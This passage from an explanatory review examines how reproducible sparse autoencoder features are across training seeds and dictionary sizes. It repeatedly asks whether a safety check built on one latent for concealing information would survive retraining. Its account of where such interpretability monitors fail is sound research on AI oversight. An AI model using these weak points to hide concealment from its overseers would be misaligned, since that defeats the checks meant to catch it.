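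If SAEs trained with different seeds each lack interpretable features that appear in another, the developer's original SAE is probably missing some too. Training with a different seed might have produced a better latent for concealment.

### Settings that change the overlap

Paulo and Belrose varied one setting at a time on Pythia 160M. The overlap between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and higher $k$, and rose with longer training. It was almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

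A developer who stops training an SAE when its reconstruction error stops improving could get a less reproducible dictionary than longer training would produce. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes SAEs trained on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Their reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Agreement between the SAEs, measured by mean maximum cosine, kept rising for more than 1,000 further epochs before levelling off at 0.73.

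In the same work, SAEs of very different sizes trained on Pythia 410M all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the agreement expected by chance, given enough training. Features in larger dictionaries might therefore recur less partly because those dictionaries need longer to settle. Paulo and Belrose trained every size on the same 8 billion tokens, except when testing the effect of training length.

Researchers disagree about which activation function gives more overlap between seeds. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the reverse in the settings they selected. They also report a more encouraging overall result, a mean cosine similarity of about 0.80 between the decoder vectors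 of their TopK SAEs after Hungarian matching. They argue that careful choices of architecture and training can make features highly consistent.

Dead latents may explain part of the disagreement. A dead latent never fires, so it learns little from the data, and there is no particular reason to expect it to match a latent from another seed. If 20 percent of an SAE's latents are dead and half of the rest are shared, the shared fraction is 40 percent when all latents are counted and 50 percent when dead ones are left out. According to Brzozowski and Chung, Paulo and Belrose suggested in a public discussion of their paper that different rates of dead latents could account for some of the conflicting results. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* leaves out latents whose own encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less, a filter meant to remove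 collapsed latents.

Two SAEs can both be accurate and still agree poorly with each other. Song and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 known features. With 160 latents, each SAE's dictionary matched the true features at a mean cosine of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each run could arrive at any of several good candidates for the same feature. This is still a problem for a qualified tool, because the new SAE may describe the model as well as the old one did but have no close counterpart to latent 14,203.

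### Earlier reports of more than 90 percent

Before Paulo and Belrose, researchers had mostly found SAEs to be stable. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports that 94 percent of latents match between pairs of GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. A latent counts as matched if the nearest decoder vector in the other SAE has a cosine above 0.7. The encoder vectors don't have to be similar, and several latents can match the same one.

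In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of SAE on GPT-2, each trained with two seeds. The ordinary kind learned to reconstruct the activations at one layer. They concluded from maximum cosine similarity that its features were similar across seeds. They give no percentage in the text, although Paulo and Belrose cite this work too for an overlap of more than 90 percent.

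The second kind only had to preserve the model's final output when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, and its features were quite different from one seed to the next. Apparently many sets of features can produce the same output through different computations in later layers. When Braun and colleagues also required the SAE to reproduce the activations in those layers, the features became similar across seeds again. An SAE's stability thus depends on how tightly its training goal constrains it.

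Paulo and Belrose attribute the higher figures in earlier work to SAEs that were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. Their own comparison on GPT-2 supports the ReLU explanation, but the size explanation is less convincing. Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, although only about 26,000 were still alive at the end. The GPT-2 SAEs behind the 94 percent figure ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. Part of the gap may come from the earlier work's more lenient test, since a latent with a similar decoder vector but a different encoder vector would pass it and fail Paulo and Belrose's.

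Small ReLU dictionaries aren't always stable either. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and at most 6,144 latents on image models, matched latents across seeds by their decoder vectors, and checked whether the encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7. On the next-to-last layers of two models, 52 and 79 percent of the sampled pairs met this condition, but on a middle layer of one of these models, only 20 percent did. The SAEs for that middle layer had 552 latents active at once, far more than the others, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap falls as more latents are active. Li trained on only 4,000 images per setting, so larger training sets might give better results.

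### SAEs that start from the same weights

Some SAEs have similar features because they started from the same weights. This may be true of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which reportedly all started from one seed. One group matched their features across neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models using the Hungarian algorithm. If the SAEs for two layers began with the same weights, latent 500 in each started as the same direction, and training may have left the two directions close together.

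Brzozowski and Chung give a clearer demonstration with archetypal SAEs, which build each decoder vector as a weighted average of reference points from the data. Their inventors had reported that these SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones, but had given every training run the same reference points and initial decoder vectors. Brzozowski and Chung trained two such SAEs on activations from Pythia 160M and found that the distance between them, defined as one minus the mean maximum cosine, was zero before training and stayed zero throughout.

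When Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal SAEs different random starts, the distance between runs was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs with different starts reached about 0.17, so they agreed better, even though archetypal SAEs are supposed to be more stable. Brzozowski and Chung use "stabilization" only for runs that begin apart and move together. Only this kind of agreement suggests that the data, rather than the starting point, determined the features.

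They also warn that the cosine can make vectors look alike just because they share a large average, as activations in language models often do. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an average of (10, 0) and a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Brzozowski and Chung found the same effect among the reference points for Pythia 160M, where subtracting the average reduced the mean cosine between points from 0.36 to 0.002. The flaw matters most for methods that keep decoder vectors close to the data's average, as archetypal SAEs do.

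Reusing the old seed, or even the old SAE's weights, might be a good way for a developer to keep latent 14,203 recognisable in the next version. But high agreement between SAEs with the same starting weights can't show that the feature would have appeared from different ones. Paulo and Belrose varied the initial weights but kept the data in the same order. In practice, a developer might change both, which would probably lower the overlap further.

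### How much depends on the 0.7 threshold

According to the EleutherAI post, the 0.7 threshold, which Paulo and Belrose did not derive from theory, excludes more than 99 percent of the latents for which the encoder and decoder matchings disagree. Those latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.33 with their partners, compared with 0.72 where the matchings agreed.

Chance alone can't produce many matches with a cosine above 0.7. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* calculates the similarity expected between two dictionaries of random vectors. For its arithmetic model, which has 128 activations per token, the final mean maximum cosine of 0.73 was 2.44 times the random level, so that level is about 0.30. Random matches are weaker in larger models. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M, the nearest of 32,768 random vectors would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with a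 given vector.

Moving the threshold changes the percentages but doesn't remove the instability. The matched cosines form a high cluster and a low cluster, so a modest shift in a threshold between them affects fewer latents than it would if the values were evenly spread. The EleutherAI post also reports results for a looser rule that drops the cosine condition and only requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. Under that rule, more than 30 percent of features in SAEs with 131,000 latents still counted as different.

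A cosine similarity threshold that suits one model may not suit another. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope, because latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs began to duplicate each other's information at a lower similarity. A 42 percent overlap may therefore mean different things in different models.

Reporting the mean cosine avoids the need for a threshold but does not show how the matches are distributed. Song and colleagues' mean of 0.80 could arise if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, in which case all features would be shared at the 0.7 threshold. It could also arise if 60 percent of pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.5. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports the same kind of average for SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, and finds only about 0.35. A developer who depends on one latent needs that latent's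 own cosine, which neither average provides.

Even latents that pass the 0.7 test as a pair may affect the model's output differently. Li removed a latent's contribution from an image model, did the same with its match from another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed this second test if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. On the middle layer, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. No pair with a lower cosine passed in any of the three main settings.

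Li's formula for the mismatch at the layer itself helps explain these failures:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ measures how similarly the two latents fire across the images, and $r$ is the overall strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Li's limit of half the size corresponds to an error of 0.25, so $c\rho$ must be at least $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't reach this even if both latents fire in the same pattern. A rule based on this error correctly predicted the result at the model's output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

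The check on latent 14,203 uses only how strongly the latent fires, so the encoder cosine matters most and the decoder vector plays no role. If activation vectors were spread evenly in all directions, two encoder vectors with a cosine of 0.7 would give values that correlate at 0.7 before the sparsity step, and one latent would account for only about half of the variance in the other. Real activations are not spread so evenly, so the correlation could be higher or lower on the answers that matter. Even so, a retrained latent could count as shared by Paulo and Belrose's definition and still flag a noticeably different set of answers.

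## Which features are unstable, and why

A developer who relies on a particular latent needs to know how likely it is to reappear after retraining. Gerasimov and colleagues trained enough SAEs to estimate this probability for each latent.

### Reappearance probability

Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs with $k = 64$, trained with different seeds on a billion tokens from GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7. (The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.) One SAE served as the anchor. For each latent $i$ in the anchor, Gerasimov and colleagues counted how many of the other $N = 95$ SAEs contained a latent with a similar decoder vector:

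$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the latent's decoder vector in the anchor and $e_j^{(s)}$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$ in SAE $s$. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A latent with a counterpart in 57 of the 95 SAEs has an estimated reappearance probability of 0.60.

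The mean over all latents was about 0.75, which means that on average about 75 percent of latents have a match in one other SAE. This is between Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent and the 94 percent from earlier work. The matching rule is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores encoder vectors.

Most latents had a reappearance probability near 0 or 1. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By this definition, 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent unstable. The remaining 38 percent must average about 0.6, since the overall mean is 0.75. Another table in the paper gives 45 and 8 percent for the same layer and dictionary size, so these shares could be off by several points.

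The share of unstable features was also lower in later layers. It fell from 22 percent at layer 4 to 3 percent at layer 10 in GPT-2, and from 4 percent at layer 7 to 0.5 percent at layer 18 in Gemma 2 2B.

Few developers would train 96 SAEs to check one latent, and a handful gives only a rough estimate of how often it reappears. If latent 14,203 had a counterpart in all five of five retrained SAEs, its true reappearance probability could still be as low as 0.55, at 95 percent confidence. To establish at the same confidence that the probability is at least 0.95, the developer would need to retrain 59 SAEs and find a counterpart in every one.

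### Sparsity mechanism and training length

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with other kinds of SAE on the same layer. In the table below, explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
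|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
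| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Among TopK SAEs, a higher $k$ improves reconstruction but makes more latents unstable. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty have almost no unstable latents but reconstruct the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

The trade-off doesn't fully explain the difference. A ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and a TopK SAE with 32 both explain about 86 percent of the variance, but 76 percent of the ReLU latents are stable, compared with 62 percent of the TopK latents. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents reconstructs as well as a TopK SAE with 80, and its share of unstable latents is a third as large. A developer who can accept more active latents may therefore gain stability with little loss of reconstruction accuracy.

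Gerasimov and colleagues trained the main TopK design on different amounts of data, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off near 8 percent. The share of stable features kept rising, but more and more slowly.

### What the unstable latents respond to

Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18 percent of tokens on average against 0.44 percent. They also tend to respond to spelling rather than meaning. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model label the latents and kept the labels that scored above 0.7. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the unstable labels and 32 percent of the stable ones. One unstable latent fires on words that begin with "wr", and one stable latent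 fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 predicted which group a latent belonged to from the labels alone, with 88 percent accuracy on 100 test cases.

This is weak evidence that latent 14,203 is stable, because its label, "concealing information", describes meaning. But a good label doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model has learned. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of the resulting latents were stable when the SAEs were retrained with new seeds, yet their labels could still score highly, so label scores alone would not have revealed the failure.

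Latents that recur also make a good dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 vectors most likely to reappear. After training on only about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its labels scored slightly higher (0.850 against 0.818 for the ordinary SAE), but it did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing a few latents affects only the intended concept (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

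An SAE can be both accurate and stable, but this requires training several SAEs first. The brief final training also lowered the reappearance probability of some latents. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that less stable directions help reconstruction and are not just random artifacts.

### A loss with many low points

An SAE's starting weights would matter little if the loss were convex, meaning that the loss halfway between any two sets of weights is never higher than the average of their losses. With a convex loss, weights that no small change can improve already have the lowest possible loss.

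A small example shows that SAE loss is not convex. Take an SAE with two latents, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with $k = 1$ and encoder vectors equal to the decoder vectors. It reconstructs the input (1, 0) perfectly, and so does an SAE with the same two latents in the opposite order. Averaging the weights of the two SAEs gives two identical latents, (0.5, 0.5). The averaged SAE reconstructs the input as (0.25, 0.25), with a squared error of 0.625, so the loss is higher midway between the two solutions than at either one.

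Matching undoes a simple reordering, so this example is harmless in itself. But a non-convex loss can also have minima that correspond to different dictionaries, and the starting weights influence which one a run reaches. TopK may strengthen this influence because the reconstruction error on an input adjusts only the $k$ latents that fire. A latent that happens to start near a common direction fires more often, so it gets more training and moves even closer to that direction.

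A shortage of latents adds to the disagreement between runs, because each run has to leave out or merge some features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on artificial data with 800 features. The latents matched true features with a mean cosine similarity of 0.75, but the latents of two SAEs matched each other at only 0.60.

Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better agreement between seeds. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tested an SAE whose encoder refines its output in five steps. On artificial data, it recovered nearly the same dictionary every time. On activations from Pythia 160M, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs compared, 0.148 against 0.166 for TopK. However, its mean cosine similarity between seeds was 0.797, slightly below TopK's 0.813. They conclude that optimisation is the main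 remaining obstacle for this design, since its encoder can represent good solutions.

### Several ways to divide the same plane

Even if training always reached the lowest possible loss, several dictionaries could share that loss. Suppose that part of a model's activations lies in a plane, and two SAEs each use three latents to cover it:

| Latent | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
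| 2 | (−0.5, 0.866) | (0.5, −0.866) |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.866) | (0.5, 0.866) |

In each SAE the three vectors are 120 degrees apart. Any point in the plane therefore lies between two of them, or on one of them, and is a sum of at most two with positive weights. For the point (2, 1.732), the sums are

$$3\,(1,\,0) + 2\,(-0.5,\,0.866) = (2,\,1.732)$$

$$1\,(0.5,\,-0.866) + 3\,(0.5,\,0.866) = (2,\,1.732)$$

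Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents. (A real SAE's one-step encoder would only approximate these weights.) Yet no vector in the first SAE has a cosine above 0.5 with any vector in the second, so by the 0.7 rule the two SAEs share no features. If the activations are spread evenly over the plane, the reconstruction loss is the same for both sets of vectors and for any rotation of them, so the seed determines which set an SAE learns.

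A check built on latent 1 of the first SAE would be unreliable after retraining. The input (3, 0) activates only that latent, at a strength of 3. In the second SAE, the same input activates latents 2 and 3, each at a strength of 3. The second SAE still encodes the information, but no single latent tracks the same property.

An L1 penalty can sometimes break the tie. The weights for the point above add up to 5 in the first SAE and 4 in the second, so the penalty on this point is lower for the second SAE. These differences cancel out if the data are evenly spread, but if the data cluster around certain directions, the penalty is lower for latents that point there. With TopK and $k = 2$, both SAEs would have a loss of zero. This difference may be one reason ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are more stable.

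If the same thing happens in real SAEs, unstable latents from different seeds should differ individually but occupy the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses, was 59 to 65 percent of the 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 80 to 81 percent for stable ones. The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE also accurately described the unstable latents in the others. A classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder vectors in one SAE worked about as well on another.

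The plane is a simplified picture of what might be going on. The shared region spans roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and even a randomly chosen region of that size would capture about 60 percent of a typical vector's squared length.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether sharing a region is enough to make features unstable. They made artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds found the 80 general features almost every time, but the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The unstable latents still spanned a more similar region across seeds than chance would produce.

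The 20 features in this test were real and distinct, so a correct answer existed and the SAEs missed it. A separate analysis of the reconstruction errors partly recovered the missing features, but it relied on knowing how many there were. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the test shows a possible mechanism and does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

### Curved concepts and similar spaces

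Some concepts don't correspond to a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and the days of the week, in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activations for such a concept lie along a curved shape, such as a loop for the days of the week.

An SAE can represent a curved shape with a small group of latents that fire together and span the space containing it, or it can tile the shape, with each latent covering one stretch. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained mostly fell between the two and used more latents than the shape required. When representing calendar years, many latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

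Bhalla and colleagues argue that this could explain why features differ between runs, because many sets of tiles cover the same curve equally well. They infer the link to seeds from the geometry, since their experiments compare only SAE designs and sparsity levels. Concealment might well be a concept of this kind, since it ranges from tact to fraud. If so, latent 14,203 might cover one part of that range, and its closest match after retraining might cover a somewhat different part.

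Evidence also suggests that the overall arrangement of features is more reproducible than the features themselves, even between different models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents from two models that fired on the same tokens. They then measured how similarly the decoder vectors were arranged in both, allowing for each model having its own coordinates. The similarity score between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs.

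These scores come from a favourable selection of latents. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top tokens, and cases where several latents shared one partner. Typically about 20 percent of the pairs remained, so a developer can't assume that latent 14,203 would be in one of them.

### What identifiability theorems assume

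Long before SAEs existed, mathematicians asked under what conditions data determine a dictionary. A dictionary is identifiable if any other dictionary that fits the data equally well differs only in the order and scaling of its vectors.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition for representations to be unique in the simpler case where the dictionary is already known. The condition uses the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that they can be multiplied by nonzero weights and summed to zero. If the spark exceeds $2m$, each activation vector has at most one representation with $m$ active latents. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most $2m$ dictionary vectors that equals zero, which contradicts a spark above $2m$.

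The plane example violates this condition. Three vectors 120 degrees apart sum to zero, so their spark is 3, but uniqueness with two active latents requires a spark greater than 4. The condition fails in the same way wherever many latents share a few dimensions.

When the SAE also has to learn the dictionary, the theorems need more. Song and colleagues adapt a result that applies if exactly $k$ latents are active, the reconstruction is perfect, the dictionary meets the spark condition and the data include a suitable set of

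$$n = k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

examples. For 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, this is about $10^{363}$. In practice far fewer may be enough. For their own small test with 16 features and $k = 3$, the formula gives 940,800 examples, yet TopK SAEs recovered the features at a mean cosine of 0.97 from 50,000. The assumption of perfect reconstruction is harder to set aside, since the GPT-2 SAEs with $k = 64$ leave 11 percent of the variance unexplained.

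Another classical condition limits the largest cosine between any two decoder vectors, ignoring sign. In the version that Bhalla and colleagues use, this cosine must be below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 0.008 for $k = 64$. No dictionary of 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions can satisfy this, because the largest cosine is at least 0.035 by the Welch bound. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so an SAE that fails it may still be stable.

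Nelson and colleagues prove a more realistic result. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and the same latent activations, apart from order and sign. Their theorem requires the following:

- The reconstruction error is small on practically every input.
- The latents that fire on any two inputs, taken together, have nearly perpendicular decoder vectors.
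- Latents fire in varied combinations, so that no two always fire together.
- The strengths of the active latents vary enough.

The difference between the two SAEs approaches zero as the reconstruction error does. The third condition could easily fail for a safety-related feature. For example, if concealment always appeared alongside talk of secrets in the training text, the data could not separate them.

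Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations. For some dictionaries, two SAEs can share every decoder vector and reconstruct equally well but activate different latents on the same input. They found a milder form of this in practice. Two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 160M had a mean cosine similarity of 0.81 between their decoder vectors, but of the matched latents active in either SAE on an input, only about 40 percent were active in both. For a check that reads activations, this overlap matters more than decoder similarity.

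Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs imply different mechanisms for the same model, they can't both be correct, but Bhalla and colleagues think the two may be equally valid descriptions. Both situations seem possible, since in the worked example either set of vectors is a fair description of the plane, while in the artificial test the SAEs missed features that were there. In either case, the developer has to find out what the new latents do.

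### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs is expensive, so it would help to recognise stable latents in a single one. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs and as unstable if it had a match in neither. They then fitted a simple classifier to six properties of each latent:

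- how often it fires
- how strongly it fires on average
- how much the reconstruction suffers without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder bias
- its crowding, which is the mean cosine between its decoder vector and the ten nearest in the same dictionary

The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, was 0.869 with $k = 64$ and a billion training tokens. Firing frequency alone scored 0.610, and guessing would score 0.5. The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 when the six properties were rescaled to that model and 0.414, worse than guessing, when they were not.

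Crowding was the best single predictor of recurrence, with a score of 0.816. Latents with close neighbours were more likely to recur, although Lim and colleagues had expected crowded regions to leave more room for rotation. Because a crowded region might always contain some latent close enough to count as a match, they also compared when the matched latents fired. The median correlation between a stable latent and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next-best candidate. The matches were therefore real, and they were best in the most crowded regions.

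Lim and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that matches are arbitrary members of a shared region. But the evidence covers only latents that recurred, so it doesn't show what happened to the others. The two papers may also conflict less than they seem to. In the GPT-2 SAEs, about 1,600 unstable latents shared roughly 500 dimensions, or about three latents per dimension. About 8,500 stable latents shared at most 768 dimensions, or at least 11 per dimension. The unstable latents therefore occupied a smaller region but were probably less crowded within it.

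At $k = 256$, only 3.4 percent of latents were stable, compared with 64 percent at $k = 64$. Part of the drop came from the 69 percent of latents that never fired, but only about 16 percent of those that fired often enough to assess were stable. Pythia 70M has 512 activations per token at this layer, so 256 active latents is hardly sparse. By the spark condition, uniqueness would require every set of 512 decoder vectors to be linearly independent, which is the strictest requirement a dictionary in 512 dimensions could meet.

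A score of 0.869 is useful mainly for choosing between candidate latents rather than for checking a single one. The classifier would still rank about one in eight pairs in the wrong order. Lim and colleagues also excluded latents that matched in only one of the other two SAEs, and these are probably the hardest to predict.

### Rare features and average losses

Gerasimov and colleagues offer some reassurance that unstable latents matter little to the model. They removed random groups of latents and measured the effect on the reconstruction. They also fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the unstable latents' lower firing rate. Based on average firing rates, the unstable groups fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable groups, yet removing them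 did much less damage on both measures.

This is good evidence about unstable latents as a group, and together with the labels it suggests that most of them track fragments of spelling that no safety check would use. But both measures are averages over all tokens. Suppose a latent fires on two tokens in a million and accounts for 5 percent of the variance on those tokens. Removing it would lower the explained variance by 0.05 × 0.000002, or 0.0000001, from 0.892 to 0.8919999. No test based on averages would detect the loss, yet a check for concealment may depend on such a latent, because most text contains no concealment.

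Rare latents also recur less reliably. Song and colleagues grouped the latents of their TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M by how often they fired, and compared each with its match from another seed:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

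The values vary widely within each group, so some very rare latents have close matches. Song and colleagues leave improving the consistency of "less frequent yet potentially critical features" as a goal for future work.

Lim and colleagues found that firing frequency was a weak predictor, but they excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. Most latents in the two rarest groups of the table would fall below that limit, so Lim and colleagues' classifier is untested on the latents for which frequency may matter most.

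The removal test also leaves out the 38 percent of latents that fall between stable and unstable, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not single out latents for deception or similar concepts. If latent 14,203 had a reappearance probability of 0.6, about average for this middle group, it could be important to the model and still have no counterpart in two out of five retrained SAEs. The chance of finding a counterpart in all of three retrainings would be 0.6³, or about 22 percent.

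## How dictionary size and other settings change the features

The retrained SAEs in those experiments kept the original settings. A developer who trains an SAE for a new model will often change some settings too, for instance by giving a larger model a larger dictionary. Such a change can alter what latent 14,203 responds to, or stop it from firing on cases it used to detect, even with a seed that would have reproduced the latent under the original settings.

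### Features that split as the dictionary grows

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on a tiny one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They called this feature splitting.

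One of the three latents responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers could not see its pattern until they noticed that it responded to a token that decodes to six spaces. The larger dictionary had revealed a distinction in the model that they had not thought to look for.

Latents often split less neatly than this. The SAE with 512 latents had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, and larger SAEs had separate latents for "the" in more specialised writing, such as texts on machine learning. But when Bricken and colleagues traced groups of related latents across dictionary sizes, they found that latents could merge as well as split. A latent in a larger dictionary may therefore correspond to two latents in a smaller one, and neither of their labels is guaranteed to fit it.

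Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, which an SAE of unlimited size would find, and that a smaller SAE would represent those features more coarsely. If so, dictionary size would matter less than it seems, because every size would describe the same features at a different level of detail.

Later work with much larger dictionaries showed that a smaller dictionary can omit features as well as summarize them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. A larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

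Extra latents also bring diminishing returns. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2 percent in the smallest. The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that fired.

### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

A larger SAE can contain both finer versions of a smaller SAE's latents and new ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, introduced SAE stitching to tell them apart. The method involves adding one latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measuring whether the smaller SAE's reconstruction gets better or worse.

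Suppose the activation vector is (2, 1) and the smaller SAE has one active latent, (1, 0), with strength 2. It reconstructs (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding a latent (0, 1) with strength 1 from the larger SAE makes the reconstruction exact, so the added latent carries new information. If the added latent is instead another copy of (1, 0) with strength 2, the reconstruction becomes (4, 0) and the error rises to 5, because the reconstruction now includes the same information twice.

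Leask and colleagues call the first kind of latent novel and the second kind a reconstruction latent. They tried this on SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents trained on GPT-2. Latents in the larger SAE tended to improve the reconstruction if their nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7, and tended to damage it if the similarity was higher. Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so they used the 0.7 threshold to separate the two kinds.

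By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents, or 43 percent, were novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where it fires, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.589, about twice the larger SAE's rise of 0.293. This larger rise supports the view that the smaller SAE lacks the feature rather than storing it in some other form.

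Two SAEs of different sizes also start from different random weights, so the seed could account for some of the mismatch. Stitching across sizes can't by itself separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

Reconstruction latents can't simply be added to the smaller SAE, but they can replace the similar latents already in it. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents with a cosine similarity above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a whole. They converted an SAE with 768 latents step by step into one with 12,288, first adding the novel latents and then making the swaps. Adding latents raised L0, swapping generally lowered it, and both steps improved reconstruction on average.

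Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square", while one with nine can have a latent for every combination and activate only "blue square". Training favours the second SAE when the dictionary is large enough because it is sparser, although it contains no new information and no longer has a latent for "blue".

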